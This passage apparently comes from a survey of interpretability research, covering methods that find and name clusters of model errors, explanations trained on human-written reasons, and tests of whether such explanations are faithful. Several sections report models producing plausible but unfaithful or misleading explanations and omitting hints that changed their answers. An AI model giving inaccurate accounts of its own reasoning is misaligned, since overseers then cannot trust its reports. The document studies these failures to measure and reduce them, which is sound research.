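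On the classifiers from the Domino tests, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. For rare slices in everyday photos, 65% of InfEmbed's top ten photos belonged to the slice, compared with 40% of Domino's. In a partial repeat of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted slices and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's reported groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's. PlaneSpot's original figures were 88% and 2%, so results from the two studies are not directly comparable.

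InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most increased the loss on a slice. In one ImageNet slice, a network misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training photos all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A method that grouped photos by subject would probably have put the snakes and clocks in separate groups.

The user still has to work out which property of the listed training examples caused the errors. Wang and colleagues added a mark to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training examples were marked X-rays. But because all the training X-rays from that age group were marked, the list alone couldn't show whether the mark or something else about the group was responsible.

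A cluster of errors may also come from wrong labels. In a set of news articles, InfEmbed found a group of 139 that the network classified correctly only 3% of the time. The network mostly answered "business" where the label was "science and technology". Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong, because the articles covered topics such as Intel's profits.

### Do people's descriptions hold up?

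Most methods leave the naming to people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the names people give correctly describe the network's errors. They showed groups of photos to 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. In each group, a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. The researchers had not planted any of these failures.

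Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 of the groups, and the other 20 were random samples of misclassified photos. Each participant saw the top 20 photos from each of 12 groups and, for each group, described the kind of photo on which the network did badly. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched for up to 40 photos that matched each description, whether or not the network had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found at least 15 matching photos, which they considered enough to judge, for 136 descriptions.

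| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photos that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. That advantage may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used CLIP to search for matching photos, and Domino also uses it to form its groups. PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half the descriptions were wrong.

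How well a description fitted the group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, with a correlation of 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors from a larger group on which the network does well. For example, "cows in meadows" would fit all 45 photos of missed cows in meadows, but the classifier recognises 95% of cows in meadows.

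People also disagreed about what the groups had in common. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. One group they agreed on was broccoli on pizza.

### Embeddings with named dimensions

Both Domino and the participants had to name groups after a method had formed them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order for text by using embeddings whose numbers already have names. The researchers feed each document to a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and pass the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. The embedding contains each feature's highest value on any token in the document. Most features have a short label, such as "mentions of dogs", that a language model wrote after comparing passages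 that activate the feature with passages that don't.

The labels let a user choose what kind of similarity to cluster by. To compare two documents, Jiang and colleagues divide the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. Suppose one document activates "dogs", "question" and "polite", and another activates "dogs", "question" and "angry". Their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. If the user keeps only the features related to tone, the similarity drops to zero. Spectral clustering then groups the documents using these similarities.

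In one test, Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times. They then kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The new clusters separated solutions with words like "first" and "then", solutions with connectives like "so" and "since", and solutions that went straight to the calculations.

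To test the names, a language model assigned each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. For the three reasoning-style clusters, it put 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions back in their original clusters. For the three clusters from ordinary embeddings, it put back 42%, 94% and 98%. Clustering by reasoning style found a pattern that the ordinary embeddings missed, but all three of its names fitted less well than the two best names for the subject clusters from ordinary embeddings.

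The same features can describe how one model's answers differ from another's. Jiang and colleagues count how often each feature appears in each model's answers to the same prompts, and a language model turns the largest differences into hypotheses. Another language model checks each hypothesis against the answers. The researchers compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models of 2025. Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than the next model, and it asked the user for more context or details more often by about the same margin. In the comparisons with several models, generating hypotheses this way used 3.5 million tokens, while having a language model read and compare the answers directly used over 25 million.

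The method isn't always more accurate than having a language model read the texts directly. For differences between film genres, a language model scored the method's descriptions at 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the true genre, while descriptions by a language model that read the texts scored 0.90. On changes of tone, the two were about equal. The features also come from Llama even when another model wrote the text, so in Grok-4's case they describe its answers and not its internal computation.

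### From a name to a reason

A name that fits a cluster may still not explain why the network failed. "Cows on beaches" accurately describes the 100 beach photos that the classifier does badly on. But the classifier may fail because it relies on grass, because it saw too few beach photos in training, or because someone labelled the beach cows wrongly. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted these three kinds of failure, and Domino could give the same name to all of them, though only the third calls for correcting labels. The cause could also be something the name leaves out. Perhaps people photograph cows on beaches from further away, and the classifier misses small cows anywhere.

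Checking further photos, as Johnson and colleagues do, wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because new photos of cows on beaches would have the same problems. Counterfactual photos would help. For example, if the classifier recognised a cow on a beach only after someone enlarged the cow, size would be a better explanation than the sand.

Jiang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Tulu-3, a language model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of its training data, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often occurred together with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a set of maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The clusters of features alone might suggest that maths problems trigger the phrase, so the researchers tested the model on new prompts that varied the subject, the number of parts and whether the problem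 involved a character. Tulu-3 also used the phrase in answers to some coding problems that had several parts and a character, and used it less for problems with neither.

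## Explanations learned from human examples

A name such as "cows on beaches" describes a group of inputs, but a user often wants to know why a network gave one answer. To build the first neural networks that wrote such explanations, researchers collected sentences in which people justified the correct labels, then trained the networks to produce similar text along with their answers.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, combine the two tasks in one loss:

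L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

The first term is L_label = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The second is L_explanation = −Σ_t log p(w_t), where p(w_t) is the probability the network assigns to word t of the person's sentence, given the preceding words. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network gives the correct label, "cow", a probability of 0.95, and a person has written the explanation "it has horns". The network gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The label term is 0.05 and the text term is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. With α = 0.6, the value Camburu and colleagues chose, the loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1.02 = 0.44. Training lowers the loss by making both the correct label and the person's words more probable. The label term needs the extra weight because the text term is a sum over words and so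 is usually much larger.

### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Explain after predicting | One network answers. An explainer then writes a reason from the input and the answer. |
| Predict from the explanation | One network writes a reason from the input. A second network answers from the reason. |
| Do both jointly | One network learns from both terms of the loss and produces both the answer and the reason. |

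In the first two arrangements, each network can train separately on its own term of the training objective. Some systems mix the arrangements. For example, the joint network in *e-SNLI* passes its predicted label to the part that writes the explanation.

### Reasons for naming a bird

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained an explainer for a classifier that recognised 200 North American bird species with 84% accuracy. They distinguished explanations of how a network reaches its output from justifications, which state how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justifications because these would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

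The explainer received the predicted species and features of the photo from the classifier. It learned from a collection of 11,788 photos, each with five sentences that people had written to describe the bird, not to give reasons for a label. The system turned its own descriptions into explanations by starting them with a phrase such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because".

A description can be accurate without helping to identify the species. "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits many birds. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that distinguish the species:

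R(w) = p(C | w)

Here w is a sentence generated by the explainer, C is the correct species, and p comes from a separate classifier that reads only the sentence. Training minimises the usual text loss minus λ times the average reward, where λ sets how much the reward counts. Because words are discrete choices, gradients of the reward cannot pass back through them. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of each generated sentence in proportion to its reward.

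Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five systems for 91 photos. The full explainer had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3 for random ranking. A system given only the species name, which therefore wrote the same sentence for every photo of that species, came second with 2.92. Using the photo thus improved the average rank only slightly. An ordinary captioning system averaged 3.11.

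The researchers also gave the explainer false labels. When given a photo of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", it described a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, although some of those colours weren't in the photo. Part of an explanation can evidently come from the label alone.

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a check for such errors. It splits an explanation into phrases about the bird's attributes and uses a separate model to look for each one in the photo. This can catch false statements about the bird, but an explanation that describes the bird correctly may still misstate how the classifier reached its decision.

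### Reasons for answers about photos

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected two datasets of reasons written by people. One covers about 33,000 questions and answers about photos, and the other covers 18,030 photos of people doing 397 activities. For the second, the researchers told each writer the correct activity and asked them to complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because".

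Their system answers first, then gives the photo, the question and the answer to an explainer. The explainer produces an attention map, which gives each region of the photo a weight, and uses the weighted regions to write its sentence. For photos where the system's answer was correct, human judges compared these sentences with ones people wrote. They found the generated sentence at least as good in 45% of cases for the questions and 38% for the activities. When the explainer learned from ordinary descriptions instead of reasons, the figures fell to 35% and 23%.

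People also marked the regions they thought justified the answer. The table shows how well each attention map agreed with those marks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking of regions.

| Attention map | Questions | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Used to answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Used to explain | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Park and colleagues present the higher numbers as a benefit of learning from written reasons, and they are a benefit if the aim is to point where a person would. But for the activities, the answering map had almost no relation to the human marks, while the explaining map had a clear one. The system apparently weighted different regions when it answered and when it explained. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of this work, acknowledges that a model need not attend to the same evidence in both steps. Attention weights are only a rough guide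 to what a network uses, but the difference between the maps is a reason to doubt that the sentences describe how the system reached its answers.

The explanations helped people judge whether the system had answered correctly. Without seeing its answer, people judged correctly 57.5% of the time for the questions, and 70% of the time when shown the explanation as well. Since the explainer receives the answer, its text can reveal the answer without revealing the reason for it.

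### Reasons for moves in a game

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define a rationalization as an explanation of a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They openly do not aim to describe the real decision process. Their example is Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They recorded 12 players thinking aloud, which gave 225 moves with remarks, and built a grammar from the remarks to generate more training text. A network then learned to translate the game state and the move into a sentence.

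According to the grammar, 69% to 80% of the sentences fitted the situation, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always chose the most common type of remark. In a separate study, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. The robot that gave rationalizations was ranked first for satisfaction most often, ahead of one that announced its moves and one that displayed numbers.

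*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with explanations from 60 players, compared two explainers. One used only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog as input, and the other used the whole board. When asked which explainer made them more confident in the agent's ability, 48 people chose the whole-board one and 15 chose the other. But the researchers had found that a game-playing agent can learn to play well from a limited window. Such an agent could not have moved because of a log outside that window, even if an explanation that mentioned the log inspired confidence. The moves that people rated in this study came from human players, so the ratings are evidence about how the explanations sound, not about any agent's decisions.

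### Reasons for relations between sentences

The *e-SNLI* dataset made it possible to compare the arrangements on a large scale. Its task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". One person explained the contradiction by saying that holding a stick means using your hands.

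Camburu and colleagues collected such explanations for about 570,000 pairs. The writers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and used some of those words in a sentence. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, about 10% were wrong or incomplete.

| Arrangement | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Jointly | 84.0% | 34.7% |
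| Predict from the explanation | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Predict from the explanation, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded the explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs. For the joint network, they counted only the 80 pairs that it labelled correctly. The comparison is not entirely fair to the joint network, because they selected it for its labels and the other networks for their text. Still, about two thirds of its correct labels came with a poor explanation.

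Camburu and colleagues argue that explanations are harder than labels to produce from shortcuts. People who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words with certain labels, such as "sleeping" in contradictions. A network that saw only the hypothesis labelled 66 of 100 pairs correctly, but a similar network scored only about 7 out of 100 for its explanations, so the shortcut isn't enough to write a good explanation. However, a network could still read both sentences to write its explanation while using the shortcut to choose its label.

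On another dataset, MultiNLI, the joint network often labelled pairs correctly but rarely explained them correctly. Without further training, it labelled 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing. In the researchers' sample, only 1.9% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off the topic.

### Why a perfect score is not enough

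The central objection to this kind of training has three premises:

1. The text term of the loss rewards a network for producing the sentence that a person wrote.
2. The person wrote a reason for the label without knowing how the network reaches its answer.
3. The network may have reached the same answer for a different reason.

So a network can score perfectly on both terms while its explanations are unfaithful. According to Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Narang and co-authors accepted that their own joint model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

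Training can even favour the false explanation. Suppose the cow classifier relies on grass, but people have written "it has horns" for the horned cow in the meadow. If the explainer gives that sentence a probability of 0.9, the text term is −log 0.9 = 0.11. If it instead gives 0.9 to the true reason, "it stands on grass", at most 0.1 is left for the sentence about horns, and the text term is at least −log 0.1 = 2.30. The label term is the same in both cases, so training pushes the explainer towards the sentence about horns.

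A classifier that did rely on horns would get the same score for the same sentence, and its explanation would be faithful. The objection therefore shows only that the loss cannot distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, not that learned explanations are false.

### Does predicting from the explanation solve the problem?

When a network answers from the explanation alone, its answer has to depend on the text, which is an advantage over an explanation added afterwards. But the network that writes the explanation may base it on something the text doesn't mention. It could detect grass and write "it has horns", and a second network could read "horns" and answer "cow". The explanation would be faithful to the second network but not to the system as a whole. If someone painted the horns out of the image, the first network might write the same sentence, and the system would still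 answer "cow".

The wording of an explanation can also reveal the label. In *e-SNLI*, explanations of contradictions often have the form "One cannot X and Y simultaneously", while those for undecided pairs often begin with "Just because". A network that saw only the human explanations predicted the correct label 96.8% of the time, but it may have relied on these phrases as much as on the reasons.

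Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this arrangement also lowers accuracy. They used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on *e-SNLI* and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with human-written reasons.

| Dataset | Answer only | Jointly | Predict from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e-SNLI* | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69% | 65% | 53% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 62% | 56% | 45% |

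One cause is that a good reason may make sense only alongside the question. A CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written reason is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The second network receives this reason and the choices, but not the question. Even with human-written reasons, adding the question raised accuracy from 85% to 90% with three choices and from 69% to 81% with five.

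### Contradictory explanations from one model

In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictions among the explanations written by the *e-SNLI* model that explained best, which predicts its label from its own explanation. They trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They then used simple rules to write contradictory versions of each explanation the model gave, for instance by deleting "not", and used the second network to generate hypotheses that might lead the model to write one of those versions.

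One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. The model classified the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" as implied by the premise, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". It classified "The guy is outside" as contradicting the premise, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 distinct contradictions from realistic inputs, or about 4.5% of the test pairs. The search counted only exact matches with the sentences written by rule, so it would have missed contradictions that were worded differently. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so contradictions don't seem to be common in ordinary use.

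A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. As Camburu and colleagues point out, the model may have made a mistake on one input and described it accurately. This is quite likely for the snowboarder, because the model chose its label from the text, and the false sentence would lead to the false label. But neither sentence explains why the model wrote one the first time and its opposite the second.

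### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same input?

The main reply to the objection is that joint training can tie the answer to the explanation. The two outputs share most of the network's weights, so learning to write about horns could lead the classifier to use horns. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for this connection in T5 models that write a label and then a reason.

The first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. It measured how many labels changed and how much the written reasons still helped a separate network find the correct label. If noise disrupted only the labels or only the reasons, the two could not be closely connected. On the CoS-E questions with three choices, both stayed fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15, and both had broken down by 20. At that point, the model's reason for its answer to the hamburger question was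 "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results.

In the second test, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in the training and test data, retrained the model and measured the quality of its reasons. They also masked the words that mattered most for the reason and measured label accuracy. In both cases, masking these words reduced performance more than masking random ones. The words that mattered for the reason affected label accuracy less than the words that mattered for the label itself, so the overlap was only partial.

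These results suggest that a model's answer and explanation are related, but they are weaker evidence that the explanation gives the real reason for the answer. Suppose one part of a network answers "cow" from the grass and another part writes about horns. Strong noise over the whole photo would hide both the grass and the horns, so this network could pass the first test. The second test is more specific, but the inputs average only 13 to 20 tokens, and almost any way of answering the hamburger question would need "hamburger" and "friends". Wiegreffe and colleagues say that a faithful model must pass both tests, but that an unfaithful one may pass them too.

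A more direct test would change the evidence that the explanation mentions, for example by painting out the horns, and see whether the answer changes. Another would plant a known shortcut in the labels but leave it out of the human-written reasons, then check whether it ever appears in the joint network's explanations. A general faithfulness score would be a poor substitute for these experiments, because the metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested in 2025 often failed to beat chance.

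## Explanations that let an observer predict the network

Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, to predict the network's outputs. It depends on what the network would do with other inputs, unlike a loss that compares an explanation with a person's sentence. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) cites an early definition by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which people receive an explanation and an input and "must correctly simulate the model's output".

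In most recent versions, the observer gets an explanation of the network's answer to one input and has to predict its answer to a counterfactual, such as the same photo without the grass. An explanation of the original answer can't simply include the new one, so it helps only if it shows the observer something about how the network responds to changes.

### Measuring the gain

The observer predicts each answer with and without the explanation. In both conditions, the observer sees the original input, the network's answer to it and the counterfactual. Suppose an observer of the cow classifier predicts 60% of its answers correctly without explanations and 75% with them. The raw gain is 15 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 40 points, so the explanations provided 15/40 = 37.5% of it.

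Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, and a negative score means the explanations mislead the observer. If accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, the raw gain would be 5 points, but the normalized gain would be 50%. Normalizing makes it easier to compare observers who start at different levels, but the score becomes unstable when the observer is already very accurate without the explanation. With 100 predictions, one extra correct prediction adds 2.5 points to the normalized gain if the observer started at 60%, and 10 points if the observer started at 90%.

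### Explanations that give away the answer

Some older tests show the observer an explanation of the network's answer and ask it to predict that answer. The explanation "this is a cow because it is a cow" would then give perfect accuracy. Giving away the answer without explaining it is called leakage.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, showed how much leakage can inflate a score. They trained one T5 model to answer and explain the e-SNLI sentence pairs, and another to act as the observer. The observer predicted 99.97% of the first model's answers from the sentences and explanations. But leakage isn't always a fault, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak the answer, and the share in e-SNLI is higher.

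Their correction doesn't remove leaking explanations. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. They then calculate the raw gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. For the other 20, it falls from 60% to 50%. The raw gain over all 100 is 18 points, but the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5 points.

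The model whose answers the observer predicted almost perfectly had an LAS of only 4.34, with a margin of error of 4.12. Human explanations scored about the same, at 4.31. On CoS-E, human explanations scored 14.73 and the same kind of model scored −1.31. People's ratings were a poor substitute for LAS because the two did not correlate well. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

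Leakage of the original answer matters less when the observer predicts a counterfactual, because the observer knows the original answer in both conditions. But language models acting as observers have other shortcuts. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave such observers a text classifier's task and class names, with no explanations or examples. They chose test inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%, but on several datasets the observers scored over 70%, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. The clearest gains came on difficult tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

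Researchers sometimes replace the class names with codes, such as "Class 0" for "surgeon", so that the observer can't just do the task itself. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that contained only the name of the predicted class. It beat every concept-based explanation method they tried, because the observer could use it to learn what each code meant. They recommend including this baseline in any such test, since a method that can't beat it may help only by revealing the class names.

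### Choosing the counterfactuals

The result also depends on which counterfactuals the observer has to predict. For three changed versions of the photo of the horned cow in the meadow, the table compares the classifier's answers with what a reasonable observer would predict. A score above 0.5 counts as "cow".

| Changed photo | Classifier | No explanation | "It has horns" | "It stands on grass" |
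|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horns painted out | Cow | Cow | Not a cow | Cow |
| Grass replaced by sand | Not a cow | Cow | Cow | Not a cow |
| Cow removed, meadow left | Cow | Not a cow | Not a cow | Cow |
| Correct predictions | – | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These changes are relevant because they affect the properties that the explanations mention. If the tester had only changed the date stamp in the corner, the classifier would have answered "cow" every time. The observer would have predicted this under every condition, so neither explanation would have made its predictions better or worse.

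Counterfactuals that are too remote cause a different problem. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. Even if the explanation is entirely faithful, an observer can't predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

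The tester should also choose the counterfactuals without looking at the explanation. Someone who had read "it has horns" might test it only on other horned cows in fields and on empty car parks, where it predicts every answer correctly. Using the same counterfactuals for every explanation also makes their scores comparable. A vague explanation can escape testing too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets the observer declare a counterfactual "unsimulatable" if the explanation doesn't determine the answer. An explanation that applied only to one cow in one meadow would predict very few answers but could be right about all of them, so the paper measures an explanation's generality as well as its precision.

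### Results for 18 language models

Mayne and colleagues took their counterfactuals from existing records in seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. A typical question describes a patient in words and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The counterfactual is another record that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

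They collected 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five mid-sized language models acted as observers, and some of them, such as Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the 18 tested.

Every model's explanations helped on average, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

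No explanation could have brought the score to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%. The model's explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The average also obscures explanations that misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

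In the income questions, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. This suggests that the misleading explanations were not mainly concealing social bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This removed part of the gain in every family.

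| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to self-knowledge. But another model's explanation produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so an outsider who knew the question and the answer could supply most of what helped the observers.

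All the observers in these tests were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compared people's predictions with and without explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### Training explainers to make a model predictable

If a score can measure explanations, it can also serve as a reward. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training a model that answers and explains together with an observer. The reward for an explanation e of answer ŷ to input x was

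r = α p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | e)

The first term is the probability that the observer gives the answer after seeing the input and the explanation. The second subtracts the probability that it gives that answer after seeing the explanation alone, which discourages leakage. The weight α balances the two terms. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable. With an approximate method that passes gradients through the text, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. That change raised the score from −15.83 to −10.08, which is still worse than giving no explanation.

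Malladi and Srivastava report much stronger results in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026). Their explainer, OPeX, is an 8-billion-parameter language model that explains a separate model. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several explanations for the same case and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

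OPeX rewards an explanation for reproducing the model's predictions on examples the explainer has seen (recoverability) and for predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs (simulatability). Recoverability alone would be a poor target, because an explainer could get a perfect score by listing every example with its answer. OPeX reached about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, so its explanations were less accurate on new inputs.

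It outperformed GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and explanations written by people. In user studies, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over strong alternatives. The user studies are important evidence because training with an automated observer could have produced wording that only language models find informative. Hase and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in their tests, where people were better at predicting human answers and models were better at predicting model answers.

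OPeX outperformed MaNtLE, an earlier explainer for classifiers, among other methods. In *MaNtLE* (2023), one variant scored higher on the paper's faithfulness measure but did not make classifiers easier to predict as the number of input features grew from five to eleven. This is a reason to reward prediction directly if prediction is the goal.

### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

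In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain its own answers. They test the explanations without an observer, by inserting text into a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. The inserted text is either a random word or a hint that supports a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

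They evaluate the model with a correlation called phi-CCT, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of influential insertions that the explanations mention, and c is the number they leave out. Of the insertions without influence, b are mentioned and d are left out. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions are influential, and the explanations mention 40 of these and 10 of the others. Then φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500 = 0.6. A model can't raise its score by mentioning everything or nothing, because neither policy correlates with influence.

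The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions from *e-SNLI* and a dataset about social situations. They then tested each model on new questions from these two datasets and on two others.

| Insertions in training and test | Model | Familiar datasets, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
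| Hints | Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Hints | Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training on hints carried over to other datasets, especially for Qwen, but training on random words did not. Hints follow a few fixed templates, so they are probably easier to recognise in a new setting.

Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama on hints after training on random words, and suggest that it may have learned a general rule about disclosing influences. But their detailed results list 0.057 for that combination, and 0.178 for a model trained on hints and tested on whether it mentioned random words. The transfer may therefore have been from hints to random words.

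They also used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this, but still left the influential words out of their explanations.

Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels only once, from the original model's answers. If a model's answers shifted during training, it could earn rewards for describing how it used to behave. They acknowledge this but did not measure how much the answers shifted.

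### Training on the most influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) build example explanations from the model's own behaviour instead of using reinforcement learning. They use occlusion, hiding one word of a text at a time and recording how much the probability of the model's answer drops.

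For example, a model might classify the text "I hate waking up early" as negative. If hiding "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.4, the word's influence is 0.5. If no other word has a larger influence, "hate" is used to make three training targets. The first names the word, the second repeats the text with the word hidden, and the third replaces the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early".

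Doi and colleagues trained two sizes of the Tulu-2 language model on 50,000 such targets at a time, mixed with some of its original training data. They count an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the model's answer. For the larger model on the sentiment task, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% when the model named a word, from 11% to 20% when it hid one and from 30% to 60% when it replaced one. Across two models, three tasks and three explanation styles, the share rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Training on correct answers alone brought little or no improvement in most cases.

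Most explanations still fail this test. Even with the constructed targets, hiding a word changed the answer only 30% to 34% of the time, because many answers don't depend on any single word.

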